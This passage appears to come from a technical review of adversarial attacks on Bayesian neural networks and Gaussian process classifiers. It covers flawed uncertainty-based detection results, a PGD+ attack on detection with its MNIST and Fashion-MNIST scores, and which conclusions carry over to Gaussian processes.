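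Smith and Gal also tested detection of attacked images on photographs of cats and dogs. For one iterated attack, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher mutual information than a randomly chosen unattacked one 73% of the time. It had higher predictive entropy only 7% of the time, so by that measure the network was usually more certain about the attacked images. They do not consider dropout alone a convincing defence.

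Even the 73% is unreliable. Some of the unattacked images contained random noise. Feng and colleagues discovered that a coding error had clipped these noisy images until nearly all of them looked alike, which made the network's predictions for them wrongly confident. After correcting this and other errors, they found that detection was no better than chance and that mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

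They also designed PGD+, an attack on detection. It uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the original budget. In their test, half the images were unmodified and half were attacked, and the detector rejected the most uncertain images first. The score is the accuracy on accepted images, averaged over all rejection rates. If the network classifies every unmodified image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that rejects all the unmodified images first scores 12.5%.

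| Dataset | Posterior | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |

The FGSM scores agree with the findings of Rawat and colleagues, since single-step attacks left the uncertainty high. PGD did much more damage even though it targeted only the label, probably because it pushed images well past the decision boundary, where uncertainty falls again.

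Feng and colleagues conclude that detection failed for every method. That is too strong for HMC on MNIST, which scored 60.2% under PGD+, still better than random rejection. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC did worse than random. It beat dropout under every attack, which suggests that better inference improves detection without making it secure. Their HMC was itself approximate, using 10,000 training images and 100 posterior samples for a network of about 100,000 weights.

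More recent work tries to add robustness deliberately. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* trains Bayesian networks against simulated attackers, including a mixture of several attacks with random variations, and tests them with PGD and PGD+. Feng and colleagues point out that earlier attempts at such training replaced the training images with attacked ones, which changes the data, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model.

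### What carries over to Gaussian processes

A GPC with an RBF kernel on raw inputs always has high variance far from the training data, so it does not have the holes found in dropout uncertainty. A hybrid model, which applies a GP to learned features, can still have such holes because of feature collapse. Feng and colleagues point out that GPs usually need learned features to handle images.

Two of the coding errors are also less of a concern for GPs, because an attacker can compute the gradient of the latent mean from a formula, without a softmax or an average over sampled networks. Zero gradients can still be misleading, as they probably were in the L2 attack on Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid.

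The cancellation argument carries over best, since its rigorous form is a theorem about GPs. Carbone and colleagues suggest that it explains the robustness of GPs reported by Blaas, Cardelli and their co-authors. But Blaas and colleagues also found adversarial examples that a gradient attack had missed. These examples show that the GPs were not robust in general, though they don't contradict the theorem, which is about gradients.

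The two-point model shows that exact inference is not enough to guarantee protection. Its posterior is exact, yet moving from x = 1 to x = −1 changes neither the variance nor the confidence. The move produces an adversarial example only if the true class stays the same. In that case, the kernel gives the wrong similarity between inputs, and a more accurate posterior would repeat the error.
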